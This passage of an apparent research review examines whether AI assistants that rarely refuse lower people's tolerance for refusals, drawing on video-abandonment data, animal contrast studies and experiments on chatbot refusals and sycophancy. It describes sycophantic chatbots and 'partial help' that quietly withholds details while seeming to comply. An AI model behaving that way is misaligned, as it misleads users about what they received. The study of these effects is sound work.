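The largest body of data comes from online video. *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior* (Krishnan and Sitaraman, 2013) analysed 23 million attempts to play a video, made by 6.7 million viewers over ten days. Software in the media player recorded how long each video took to start and whether the viewer gave up first. Hardly anyone gave up in the first two seconds. After that, the share who gave up rose by about 5.8 percentage points with each extra second, so roughly one viewer in six would give up during a five-second wait.

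Viewers gave up waiting sooner for short videos, such as news clips, than for films and long television episodes. Sitaraman's later paper, *Internet Performance*, adds that people were more willing to sit through an advertisement before the video than to watch a spinning loading wheel.

The comparison most relevant to AI is between viewers with fast and slow connections, because people with fast connections are presumably used to videos that start at once. Krishnan and Sitaraman could not assign people to connections at random, so they paired each abandoned view on one type of connection with a randomly chosen abandoned view of the same video, in the same country, on another type. For fibre and mobile, a pair scored +1 if the fibre viewer gave up sooner, −1 if the mobile viewer did, and 0 if they gave up at the same moment. Matching on the video means that a difference can't arise just because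 fibre customers choose duller videos.

Across about 15,000 pairs, the average score was 38.25%. If there were no ties, this means the fibre viewer gave up first in about 69% of pairs and the mobile viewer in 31%. Viewers on cable and on DSL (broadband over a telephone line) were also more patient than fibre viewers. There was no clear difference between cable and DSL viewers (p = 0.06, above the study's threshold of 0.01).

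Sitaraman concludes that people with faster connections expect more speed and so have less patience. He also argues that an internet "fast lane" for companies that pay extra would make users less tolerant of everyone else's sites. Netflix and Vimeo cited the results when they campaigned for net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike.

The data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. People with different types of connection may also differ in income, age or circumstances. Someone watching on a phone at a bus stop has fewer other things to do than someone at home with a computer, and may wait longer for that reason alone. Krishnan and Sitaraman acknowledge that they could not measure viewers' age or gender. They also identified viewers by a cookie in the media player, so one person's phone and home computer would count as two viewers. Nobody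 followed a household before and after it got fibre, which would be a much better test of whether faster connections make people less patient.

Another problem with the matching is that it includes only abandoned views. Suppose a video starts after three seconds on fibre and after ten seconds on a phone. Only the phone user can give up waiting at eight seconds, because the fibre user's video is already playing. Fibre users who give up will therefore tend to do so earlier, even if they are as patient as everyone else.

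The overall abandonment rates have a similar flaw. The ten-second rate includes everyone who quit before then but excludes people whose videos had already started. Faster connections start more videos early, so this calculation makes fibre users look less patient than they are. It probably also overstates the rise in abandonment for everyone. Some of the 38% gap may well reflect real impatience, but it is hard to say how much.

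### Moving from a larger reward to a smaller one

Experiments on animals avoid most of these problems because the researcher decides which animals get the better treatment. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes a 1928 experiment in which Elliott trained rats to run a maze for bran mash, then switched them to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. The rats slowed down and took more wrong turns. They also ran more slowly than rats that had received sunflower seeds all along.

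Animals moved from a large reward to a small one perform worse than animals that always had the small one, an effect psychologists call successive negative contrast. In Crespi's 1942 runway experiment, rats switched from 256 food pellets to 16 ran more slowly than rats that had received 16 from the start.

Contrast can also involve something that looks like anger. In another experiment from 1928, Tinklepaugh trained rhesus monkeys to expect a banana and then gave them lettuce, which they would normally eat. The monkeys searched for the banana, rejected the lettuce and behaved aggressively towards the experimenter.

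Contrast usually fades, though. In the standard modern version, rats drink a 32% sugar solution for several days and then get a 4% solution. At first they drink less of it than rats that have only ever had 4%, but they usually catch up within a few daily sessions. Repetition can weaken the effect too. Capaldi and Lynch (1967) found that rats in a runway showed contrast the first time their reward shrank, but not when it shrank again after a return to the larger reward.

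This matters for AI because people move back and forth between their assistant and humans such as pharmacists, which makes them more like Capaldi and Lynch's rats the second time round. By that analogy, an accommodating assistant might make the first few human refusals feel worse but have little effect on later ones.

Animals also seem to cope better with losing a reward if they were occasionally disappointed during training. Rats that lose a reward drink more alcohol when it is available, but the increase is smaller or absent in rats whose earlier rewards sometimes failed to arrive. If people respond similarly, an assistant that occasionally refuses would prepare its users for refusals better than one that never does. This extrapolation from rats should be tested in people before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

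### Do people show the same contrast?

The human evidence is thin and mixed. In 1970, Weinstein and Colucci gave 24 students 15 multiplication problems to solve in their heads (*Negative incentive contrast effects with verbal reinforcement*). One group of six earned three points after most answers, another earned one point, and a third earned nothing. The fourth group dropped from three points to one after the eleventh problem. On the last four problems, these students took longer to answer than those who had earned one point throughout.

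The result matches the animal experiments, but it has a simpler explanation. The instructions told students that they would earn more points the closer they came to the right answer. A student who suddenly received one point instead of three had good reason to think the last answer was wrong and take more care with the next one.

Cox, Weitz and Lieberman (1975), in *Shifts in magnitude of reward with humans in the "straightaway"*, found no contrast. They had 44 adults and 44 children roll a marble down a sloping track into a cup. The adults earned points towards their course grade, and the children earned tokens for sweets. Changing the size of the reward partway through did not affect performance. But even before the change, people earning large rewards had performed no better than people earning small ones, so the experiment had little chance of detecting contrast.

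Two other results give the idea more support. Newborns who alternated between sugar water and plain water sucked less at the plain water than newborns who had only had plain water. Adults who had just made choices about a hypothetical $5,000 were less willing to wait for a hypothetical $500 than adults who had just made choices about $50. This last experiment is the closest to a test of patience, and it suggests that a recent comparison can make waiting seem less worthwhile. However, the comparison came only minutes earlier, and the money was hypothetical.

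It can also be hard to tell whether someone is comparing a reward with what they got in the past or with what others get. Capuchin monkeys sometimes refuse cucumber when a partner receives a grape, which Brosnan and de Waal interpreted as an objection to unequal treatment. According to *Inequity aversion in dogs*, Roma and colleagues later showed that capuchins could become less willing to accept cucumber just because they had eaten grapes before. Brosnan and de Waal replied that the monkeys in their own data had reacted the same way whether or not they had received a grape earlier. The man at the pharmacy might resent a refusal because his assistant always helps him, or because his neighbour got the antibiotics last week.

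### Does the effect stay where it started?

For contrast to spill over, the man has to react badly to a pharmacist because of how an assistant treated him. An experiment with rats provides some evidence against this kind of spillover. *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning* reports that the same rats drank 32% sugar solution in one setting and 4% in another. When they were then given 4% in both, they showed contrast in the setting where they had previously had the stronger solution, compared with the one where they had always had the weaker solution.

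Even there the effect was small. The rats drank about as much in both places, and the only difference was shorter bursts of licking during the first two minutes, which suggests they enjoyed the drink less. The animals seem to have learned what to expect in each place instead of forming a general standard for sugar water. If people do the same, they will expect instant help at a keyboard and a queue at the pharmacy. Spillover is still possible, because all the rats had tasted the stronger solution and the weaker one may have disappointed them slightly in both places.

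The best-known claim that a convenience makes people impatient in other settings is about fast food. In *You Are How You Eat*, Zhong and DeVoe tested it in three experiments with students.

- In the first, 57 students watched a screen on which fast-food logos or blank squares flashed for 12 milliseconds, too briefly to recognise. They then read a description of Toronto with no time limit. Those exposed to the logos finished in about 70 seconds on average, compared with 84 for the others.
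- In the second, 91 students recalled either a fast-food meal or a trip to buy groceries. The fast-food group then rated time-saving products, such as two-in-one shampoo, as more desirable (3.70 out of 7, compared with 3.07).
- In the third, 58 students rated the look of several logos, which included either McDonald's and KFC or two cheap diners. They then chose between $3 now and a larger sum in a week. Those who had seen the fast-food logos wanted 17% interest to wait, compared with 11% for the rest. That is a difference of about 21 cents.

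If these results are right, a reminder of fast food makes people hurry in activities unrelated to eating. But Zhong and DeVoe tested the effect of thinking about speed, not the effect of years of fast service. The experiments did not give anyone better or faster service, and nearly all the students in every group must have eaten fast food many times before. The equivalent for AI would be to show the man ChatGPT's logo just before he walks up to the counter.

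PsyPost's *Like some happiness with that* describes follow-up work by the same researchers with a better control. Some participants saw pictures of food in takeaway packaging, while others saw the same meals on ordinary plates. The packaging made people more impatient, and they then enjoyed photographs of natural beauty or an operatic aria less. Participants still only saw pictures of the food, though, and the effect was again immediate.

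Direct replications of the fast-food experiments by independent teams are hard to find, so the best guide is how similar experiments have fared. Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, repeated three experiments on whether a prompt can change people's willingness to wait for money, which is what Zhong and DeVoe measured in their third experiment. Pictures of poverty and thoughts of death did not have the effects that the original researchers had reported. Only the third prompt, which involved imagining the future, worked as before, and it requires deliberate thought about time, unlike glancing at a logo.

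The research that inspired the fast-food experiments has also replicated poorly. Zhong and DeVoe supported their claim that a very brief exposure can change behaviour by citing a 1996 paper by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, which reported that students walked more slowly after reading words related to old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) notes that the original effects were around one standard deviation, in two studies of 30 people each. A replication published in 1998 found effects about a quarter of that size, which could have been chance, and another in 2012 failed. The fast-food samples were two to three times as large, but still small. Until someone repeats the fast-food experiments with several hundred people, they are weak evidence that convenience makes people impatient at all, let alone that the impatience spreads.

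### Have people become less patient over the decades?

If each new convenience made people less patient in general, patience should have declined over the past half century. *Fast food and financial impatience* (2013) reports evidence of a decline. Household saving rates fell steeply over three decades as fast-food restaurants spread through rich countries. Households also saved less in neighbourhoods with more fast-food outlets relative to full-service restaurants.

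Saving is a poor measure of patience over such a long period, because it also depends on how easily people can borrow, how much their homes are worth and what pension they expect. The neighbourhood comparison avoids some of these problems, but fast-food chains choose where to open, and people with little time or money may live near them for other reasons.

The evidence that the web made people less patient is no stronger. In 2006, Jupiter Research interviewed 1,058 online shoppers and concluded that the average shopper would abandon a page that took more than four seconds to load. Later research found that a delay of 400 milliseconds was enough to make people search less, and Krishnan and Sitaraman mention this as a sign that users have become more impatient. But people can search less on a slower site without abandoning it, and they may have done so in 2006 too.

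The best long-run evidence suggests that children have become more patient. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. In 2018, the psychologist Stephanie Carlson and colleagues compared American children aged three to five who had taken versions of the test in the 1960s, the 1980s and the 2000s. The children in the 2000s waited an average of about two minutes longer, out of a possible ten, than those in the 1960s. Most adults in an accompanying survey expected today's children to give up sooner.

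These were young children waiting for a treat, and changes such as more preschool education could have outweighed any harm from convenience, so the result doesn't prove that fast services have no effect on patience. It does show that children can get better at waiting while conveniences spread, and that most people can be wrong about the trend. Doctors and teachers who feel that people have become more demanding may be wrong too.

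### A delay is not a denial

Even solid evidence about waiting would apply only partly to refusals. A person facing a delay can still get what they want and can decide whether it is worth the time, but a person who is refused can't get it at all, at least from that source. The man at the pharmacy can't get the antibiotics by waiting longer. He can accept the answer, argue or go somewhere else, and patience helps only with accepting it.

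The video data include something closer to a denial, when a video failed to play at all and the viewer left the site. Krishnan and Sitaraman paired these viewers with others who had not met a failure, matching them on connection type, country, site, approximate time of visit and how much they had watched before. Those who had met a failure were less likely to return within a week, by a net 2.32% of pairs. The difference was also small in the unmatched data, where 25% of viewers returned after a failed visit and 27% after a normal one.

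Animals that find no reward often put more effort into the next option. When rats in a pair of connected runways found nothing at the end of the first, they ran faster down the second. The man who leaves the pharmacy and starts searching for a website that will sell him the pills is behaving similarly. His search doesn't have to mean he has become less patient, since the rats' extra effort came from the missing reward.

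None of these experiments included a reason for the denial. A broken video player serves no purpose that a viewer could respect, and an empty food dish does not protect the rat. A pharmacist can explain that the infection is probably viral, that antibiotics would not help and that needless use breeds resistant bacteria. The explanation may persuade the man that refusing is part of a pharmacist's job, or it may give him something to argue with. People's patience with delays might not predict how they react to a refusal. Someone who closes a video after three seconds might still accept a well-explained refusal without complaint.

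## How do people react when an AI assistant refuses?

Studies of waiting are only a rough guide to refusals, but since 2024 several research groups have measured how people react when an AI assistant turns down a request. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. After each question, a response appeared as if an AI system were typing it. One group always got an answer, which was false half the time. Each of the other four groups got either two or four refusals, with or without a reason, and half of their remaining responses were true and half false. Everyone rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

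People liked true answers best and refusals least. False answers scored about 0.75 points lower than true ones, while refusals scored nearly two points lower than answers in general. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so mistaking false answers for true ones does not fully explain why they preferred them to refusals. But nobody had told participants which answers were false, and the published averages imply that they rated the false ones about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy. They seem to have preferred an answer that might be right to no answer, which is more reasonable than preferring one they knew was wrong.

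The bare refusals were one sentence saying that the system was unable to answer. The explained ones added that it had not found enough relevant information, or had found conflicting information. Among people who received two refusals, the explanation raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. Among those who received four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could have been due to chance. The second group saw each of the two explanations twice, and the repetition may have made them look like stock excuses.

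Refusals without an explanation scored almost exactly the same whether people met two or four of them. Both scores were close to 1, the bottom of the scale, so even if a rare refusal bothers people more than a common one, there was almost no room for the difference to appear. The result therefore doesn't show that frequency matters only when refusals are explained.

People disliked the refusals, but the five groups gave the system similar ratings at the end on 13 items, including how competent and trustworthy it seemed and whether they intended to use such a system again. The refusals also don't seem to have lowered satisfaction with the other answers. Average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group that always got answers and 3.21 in the group that got two explained refusals. If people had rated 16 answers at 3.38 and two refusals at 1.91, the average would be 3.22, so the refusals themselves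 account for nearly all of the difference.

However, people rated the answers as equally accurate whether or not the system ever refused, so admitting ignorance on some questions did not make it more believable on the rest. Those who most disliked uncertainty rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so an assistant that never refuses may most easily mislead the people who would most welcome it.

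All of these refusals were for lack of knowledge, which gives users little to argue with, whereas a refusal for safety suggests that the system could help but won't. The participants had not chosen the questions, nothing in their lives depended on the answers, and half of them finished the whole study in under 17 minutes.

### Refusing for safety

The wording of a refusal affects how people react, both when an assistant is unable to do something and when its provider's policies restrict it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared several styles of refusal in two studies, one for each case. Brief refusals without a reason frustrated people most and were rated the least useful, appropriate and relevant. Participants generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else.

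*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focused on safety and also varied the user's purpose. Each of 480 participants played a role while making eight requests to chatbots. A participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone looking for jokes to use against a particular group of people. The request had the same neutral wording in both cases, so only the participant knew the purpose. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance, in five styles.

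| Style | What the assistant does | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | Answers the request completely | Best |
| Partial help | Gives general information, leaves out details the user could act on, and does not mention refusing | Less than half the loss in positive ratings that a bare refusal caused |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | Between partial help and a bare refusal, and slightly better than redirection |
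| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | Between partial help and a bare refusal |
| Bare refusal | Declines in a sentence | Worst |

The user's purpose explained almost none of the variation in ratings. People playing someone with a harmful purpose also preferred full help. If anything, they reacted worse to a refusal than people with an innocent purpose did, the opposite of what we would expect if people accept refusals they deserve. But these participants were acting, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how well they stayed in character. Participants told to play a troll may have reacted badly because they assumed a troll would be annoyed.

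The best predictor of every rating was how well the response matched what the person had expected. This fits the disconfirmation model, in which a refusal hurts more when people were counting on help, but it isn't strong evidence for it because participants reported the match only after reading the response. Someone annoyed by a refusal may decide that it wasn't what they had expected, much as restaurant customers recalled higher expectations after a bad meal. To find out whether expecting help makes a refusal worse, researchers would have to change what people expect before they ask.

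Zheng and colleagues also asked people what the assistant should have done. Their views of what was ethically appropriate depended strongly on the response they had just received, even after accounting for the purpose of the request. Because the researchers had assigned the responses, this is some evidence that an assistant can influence its users' ideas of proper behaviour. In the service model, those ideas are part of desired service, which changes slowly and would be hard to lower again. The result may also just reflect people's tendency to call a response appropriate when they liked it.

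### Is partial help a refusal people accept?

Partial help seems to let an assistant refuse people without upsetting them, but this may be because some participants did not notice the refusal. By definition, the assistant gives a deliberately vague or incomplete response without saying that it is leaving something out, which creates what Zheng and colleagues call "an illusion of compliance". High ratings from participants who missed the refusal would show that people mind a refusal less when they can't see it, but would reveal little about how much refusal they would knowingly accept.

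Suppose the man with the sinus infection asks his assistant which antibiotic to take and at what dose. The assistant might help only partially, with three friendly paragraphs on how doctors choose antibiotics. He could be satisfied until he realises that he still doesn't know which drug to take or how much. Then he either asks again or starts to wonder what else the assistant leaves out. A rating taken immediately after the first reply wouldn't capture either reaction.

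Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied people who use chatbots for mental health support. One of them thought soft refusals, which change the subject without openly declining, could feel gentler to newcomers. After long use, she saw them as "camouflage" that made it harder to tell what was going on, and she had come to prefer blunt refusals because she could recognise them. This is only one person's experience, but it is a reason to doubt that the most popular refusal style after one exchange will still be the most popular after a year.

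For now, users don't often get partial help. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models from 2025 and earlier used it less than the other ways of refusing. Several of the reward models they tested, which score answers during training, ranked it last.

### When the assistant seems to be on your side

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. In the interviews, the users described what they had expected before the assistant refused. One had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbots and heard friends describe wonderful conversations with ChatGPT, so he came to see it as something like a friend. When it declined to discuss a subject, he was furious: "how dare you? You're my friend". Another user regarded the assistant as a tool and knew that safety rules had caused the refusal, but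 he still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help him during an argument online.

Articles and friends had shaped some of the users' expectations before they tried an assistant. Similarly, new voters on Chatbot Arena were already harsher on their first visit. Using the assistant then often confirmed what people had hoped for. One woman whose parent had died felt listened to and gained insights into her grief, and she moved from using the assistant for administrative tasks to having very personal conversations with it.

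Some refusals also felt like accusations. One user remarked that a single drink now tired him more than several had when he was young. The assistant said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He stopped feeling that it was on his side and began to wonder what the company might do with what he had told it. Another user felt ashamed when a refusal implied that she had brought up something inappropriate.

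The usual wording of refusals may contribute to these feelings. Li and colleagues found that most refusals of harmful requests gave an ethical reason, which they point out places the fault with the person asking. A refusal that cited the provider's rules would not. Human speakers often soften a refusal by hedging, but none of the 77 refusals that the researchers labelled by hand did so. Li and colleagues did not measure how users felt about the wording. In the interviews, though, users preferred refusals that blamed the system's limits. One praised Replika, a companion app, for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic.

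Anger at a refusal can also fade. In the survey, users and professionals read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for effects within hours and 4.07 for effects over days, weeks or longer. They were judging other people's experiences, but one interviewee had changed his mind about his own. He was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Others found the same kind of referral useless or insulting because they could not get to a service or did not trust it.

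Most experiments on refusals ask people for a rating within seconds, when they are likely to be most annoyed. These ratings overstate how much tolerance people have lost if the annoyance soon fades, as when a patient shouts at a pharmacist for refusing a request on Saturday but is grateful by Tuesday. The immediate reaction still matters because the pharmacist has to deal with it.

These accounts fit the idea that high expectations make refusals hurt more, but they can't establish it. The people who expected most were often also lonely, grieving or in distress, and any of these could make a refusal harder to take. Only 13 of the 32 users in the survey had experienced a refusal while seeking support. People looking for comfort may also react very differently from people who want a spreadsheet formula.

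### Losing a freedom

A refusal might hurt because it disappoints people, or because they feel that someone has taken something away from them. When people think someone is restricting a freedom they believed they had, they feel driven to win it back, a response called reactance. They may get angry, become more stubborn or look for a way round the restriction. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in a 1966 book.

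Disappointment alone might lead the man at the pharmacy to think less of the pharmacist, but reactance would also make him push back. Reactance theory predicts a stronger reaction if he had believed he was free to buy the antibiotics. If he had always known that they require a prescription, the refusal would not take away a freedom he thought he had.

This suggests that an AI's refusal should provoke people more when they are used to getting its help. Someone who has spent months with an assistant that does nearly everything they ask may come to feel free to command it, while a new user has had no time to form that belief. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that accommodating assistants could lower tolerance for their own refusals. It is weaker support for the idea that they also lower tolerance for refusals from people, because feeling free to command a chatbot doesn't obviously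 make anyone feel free to command a pharmacist.

Chatbots can provoke reactance. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as order a burger and fries against dietary advice. A chatbot then told them bluntly what they should do instead, made a polite suggestion, or let its disapproval slip out and corrected itself. The blunt version caused more reactance than the polite one and left people less inclined to follow the advice. People found the polite version more persuasive but rather dull.

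None of these chatbots refused anything, and the user could still order the burger. Two earlier findings that Cox and colleagues review suggest that politeness may work differently when a request is refused. In one study, people generally thought a robot should respond to an inappropriate request directly and formally. In another, people who turned down a friend with softer words such as "could" or "may" seemed polite, but the friend did not necessarily stop asking. Polite wording may therefore improve only one part of people's tolerance for refusal, by sparing their feelings without making them give up any sooner.

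Outside the laboratory, users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older model for most of them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from nine days of the protest. Among posts that described the change in coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Expressions of grief did not follow the same pattern. The link between coercive terms and the language of rights is consistent with reactance, in which people who feel coerced try to regain their freedom.

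The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because only 31 posts used coercive language and the whole collection came from 381 accounts. Posts that said users had lost a choice, but did not call the change coercive, were no more likely than others to mention rights. Lai's counts of coercive language and rights complaints also overlap somewhat, since writing that a company forced a change on you is close to complaining about your rights. Users were also reacting to OpenAI withdrawing a product, which differs from an assistant declining a request.

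Replika comes closer to the sequence the claim requires, in which an assistant accommodates users and later refuses them. In 2023 the company removed erotic role-play from companions that had previously engaged in it. According to a case study that Lai summarises, users expressed grief and betrayal, and some treated the change as equivalent to the companion's death. New users who had never had the feature could hardly have reacted this way. But the users most used to the companion's compliance were probably also the most attached to it, and this case can't separate the effects of the two.

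### The experiment nobody seems to have run

The experiment proposed earlier for human refusals would also work for AI refusals. People would first use either an accommodating or a strict assistant, and then an assistant would refuse a request from them. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Nahar and colleagues compared systems that refused never, twice or four times. The comparison can't show how people who always got answers would react to a refusal, because that group never met one. In the other groups, refusals came at random points, so one person might meet the first refusal immediately and another after a dozen answers, and the averages combine the two. The researchers say that longer exposure and different patterns of refusals remain to be studied.

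The refusal rates were also much higher than people usually encounter. Even the "rare" condition had refusals in 11% of responses, whereas current assistants decline well under 1% of most everyday requests. A system that fails to answer four out of 18 general-knowledge questions looks incompetent, so people could dislike its refusals for that reason rather than because of what they were used to. Nearly three quarters of the participants used AI tools at least a few times a week. They arrived with expectations from hundreds of earlier conversations, and 15 minutes was unlikely to change those much.

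Adding one question to the study would turn it into a modest version of the missing test. After the 18 responses, the researchers would give everyone the same refusal and compare people who had always got answers with those who had met four refusals. They would need to measure more than satisfaction, since those scores were already near the bottom of the scale. They could count how many times people rephrased the question, or offer a small payment for finding the answer and see who looked elsewhere. This would test only the effect of short-term contrast, and a longer study would be needed to test habits built over months.

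The closest study varied how often an AI assistant was right, not whether it refused. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an assistant. In the first of their four experiments, with 123 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They then measured how well it could persuade people in the fifth.

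Past experience made a large difference to whether participants went along with an assistant, but only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Across the experiments, people with this feedback went along with a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. People without feedback did not learn which kind they were dealing with, and went along with the unhelpful assistant 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

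These results concern persuasion rather than tolerance, but they are useful for designing the missing experiment. Users can see for themselves when an assistant openly refuses, so they may learn how often it refuses much faster than how often it is wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the assistant from the start. Good advice did not raise their trust much further, while bad advice lowered it. If people likewise arrive expecting compliance, another hour with an accommodating assistant will hardly affect them, and most of the difference between its users and those of a strict assistant will come from the strict one lowering expectations. Finding no difference between an accommodating assistant and an ordinary one would then be very weak evidence against an effect, because both groups would already have spent years with accommodating assistants.

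### A good record can earn forgiveness

Being used to good treatment could also make people more tolerant. A restaurant's regular customers may forgive a bad meal that would drive away a first-time visitor. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, tested something similar with 208 people who judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. The algorithm made a mistake either early or late in the series. Trust fell and soon recovered in both cases. People relied significantly less on the advice after an early mistake, but not after a late one.

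Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, and that this trust makes them more tolerant when it makes a mistake. By the same reasoning, someone whose assistant has helped with a thousand requests might not mind much when it declines the next one. A late mistake could also matter less because people have settled into a routine by then and are paying less attention.

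People are less forgiving of a system with little track record. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong, and trust dropped immediately. The researchers tried confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, and a chance for users to give feedback, but none of these restored trust better than the others. As the model went on answering, trust recovered quickly at first and then more slowly. These results are consistent with people being less forgiving of early mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no late mistake for comparison.

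In the simple formula for satisfaction, S = aE + b(P − E), E stands for expectations and P for performance. A good record raises expectations, which makes users more forgiving of a failure if a is larger than b and more resentful if b is larger. The legal cases suggest that a can be larger for mistakes, at least over 14 decisions. The reactions of users who felt betrayed by a chatbot suggest that b can be larger for refusals.

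That difference may arise because people can excuse a mistake as an accident, while a refusal looks deliberate. The users in the interviews were angry because they felt that an assistant they thought was on their side had decided not to help. Refusals for lack of knowledge fall somewhere in between, which may be why people in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues disliked the refusals but didn't rate the system lower. Nobody has yet compared a late mistake with a late refusal from the same assistant, which would show whether the credit that leads people to excuse a mistake also leads them to excuse a refusal.

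Even if it does, the goodwill applies to the assistant that earned it. Jones and colleagues found in their last experiment that a helpful record increased people's reliance on AI advisers more than their reliance on human ones. Users could therefore keep forgiving AI refusals and still become less patient with people, so the fourth step of the chain could hold even if the third failed. The man with the sinus infection might not mind that his assistant turns him down once a month, because it has helped him hundreds of times, but he might be less patient with a pharmacist who has never helped him and starts by saying no.

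## Does an accommodating assistant change how people treat and judge each other?

Using an assistant could make people harder on each other in two ways. It could raise their standards, so that a friend or a pharmacist compares badly with the assistant. The man with the sinus infection, for example, might think less of the pharmacist because his assistant is more helpful. People could also get used to giving an assistant orders and start talking to humans the same way. The man might then talk to the pharmacist the way he types to his assistant, even if he thinks she does her job well.

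The two processes need different experiments. Researchers test for a raised standard by varying how the assistant behaves. They can test for habit by keeping its behaviour the same and varying whether people think they are dealing with a machine.

### Talking to a friend after talking to a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports five experiments that bear on whether accommodating assistants raise the standard people hold each other to. All five used GPT-4o, with instructions either to support whatever the user thought (the sycophantic version) or to present several perspectives without taking sides (the neutral version). Because GPT-4o tends to agree with people even without being told to, the neutral version needed a second step that removed validating phrases from its first draft. Both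 versions answered every question, so the experiments varied how much the assistant agreed with users but not whether it did what they asked.

In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal problem and rated the kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted far more understanding and care (d = 0.77) and more validation (d = 0.64) from people than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) In the second, 391 people discussed their problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic one higher on care (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but not on information. A sycophantic chatbot thus provides the kinds of support that people said they wanted mainly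 from friends, which gives them a reason to compare the two.

In the third experiment, 592 people each named a confidant, discussed a problem with one of the chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with the confidant about the same problem would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make the confidant understand them (d = 0.18). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had made no difference.

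The same people also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). This suggests a simpler explanation than higher expectations of friends, because anyone who is finished with a subject will find another conversation about it a chore. If so, the chatbot gave people another place to discuss the problem without changing what they expect of friends. The participants never had the second conversation, so the experiment can't show whether it would actually have taken more effort.

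### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth experiment is the most important because it lasted long enough for standards to change. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm because people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

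| Outcome | Primary outcome? | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close people rather than the AI for advice | Yes | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| Feeling understood by other people | Yes | No clear difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | Yes | No clear difference (d = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Yes | No clear difference (d = 0.06) |
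| Satisfaction with social interactions | No | Lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with others | No | No clear difference (d = −0.03) |

The sycophantic and neutral groups saw other people the same amount and felt about equally well understood by them, but the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied. In the disconfirmation model, a higher standard could produce this pattern.

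The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not a main test of their hypotheses, so this result is less secure than a primary outcome would be. Three of the four primary outcomes showed no clear effect. A study that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a small difference by chance, and the statistical correction covered only comparisons between groups within each hypothesis, not the full set of outcomes.

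To explain the lower satisfaction, the researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change. They examined the gap between how well participants felt other people understood them and how well they felt the AI did. Participants rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI in the neutral group, but only 0.13 points higher in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, or about 0.08 of the 0.19 points. Feeling understood by the AI did not account for the difference on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction fell because the AI came so close to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

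That would be a raised standard, but the analysis is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the gap depends partly on how participants rated the people around them. People who feel that their friends don't understand them will tend to have a narrow gap and an unsatisfying social life, whatever their chatbot is like. The gap could therefore predict satisfaction only because it includes the ratings of people. If so, feeling understood by the AI should not predict satisfaction by itself, and the researchers found that it didn't.

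It is unclear whether talking to the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or talking to the neutral one raised it. Comparisons with the groups that had a challenging chatbot or none could help, but the paper's main text gives satisfaction figures only for the sycophantic and neutral groups. The group with no chatbot also completed only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly record to compare.

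The challenging group is more relevant to tolerance because its members regularly heard disagreement. They felt less understood than the sycophantic group and found the conversations less helpful, but their general mood over the three weeks was no worse. If practice with disagreement makes people easier to satisfy, this group should have been the happiest with their friends. The researchers have published their data, so others can check this.

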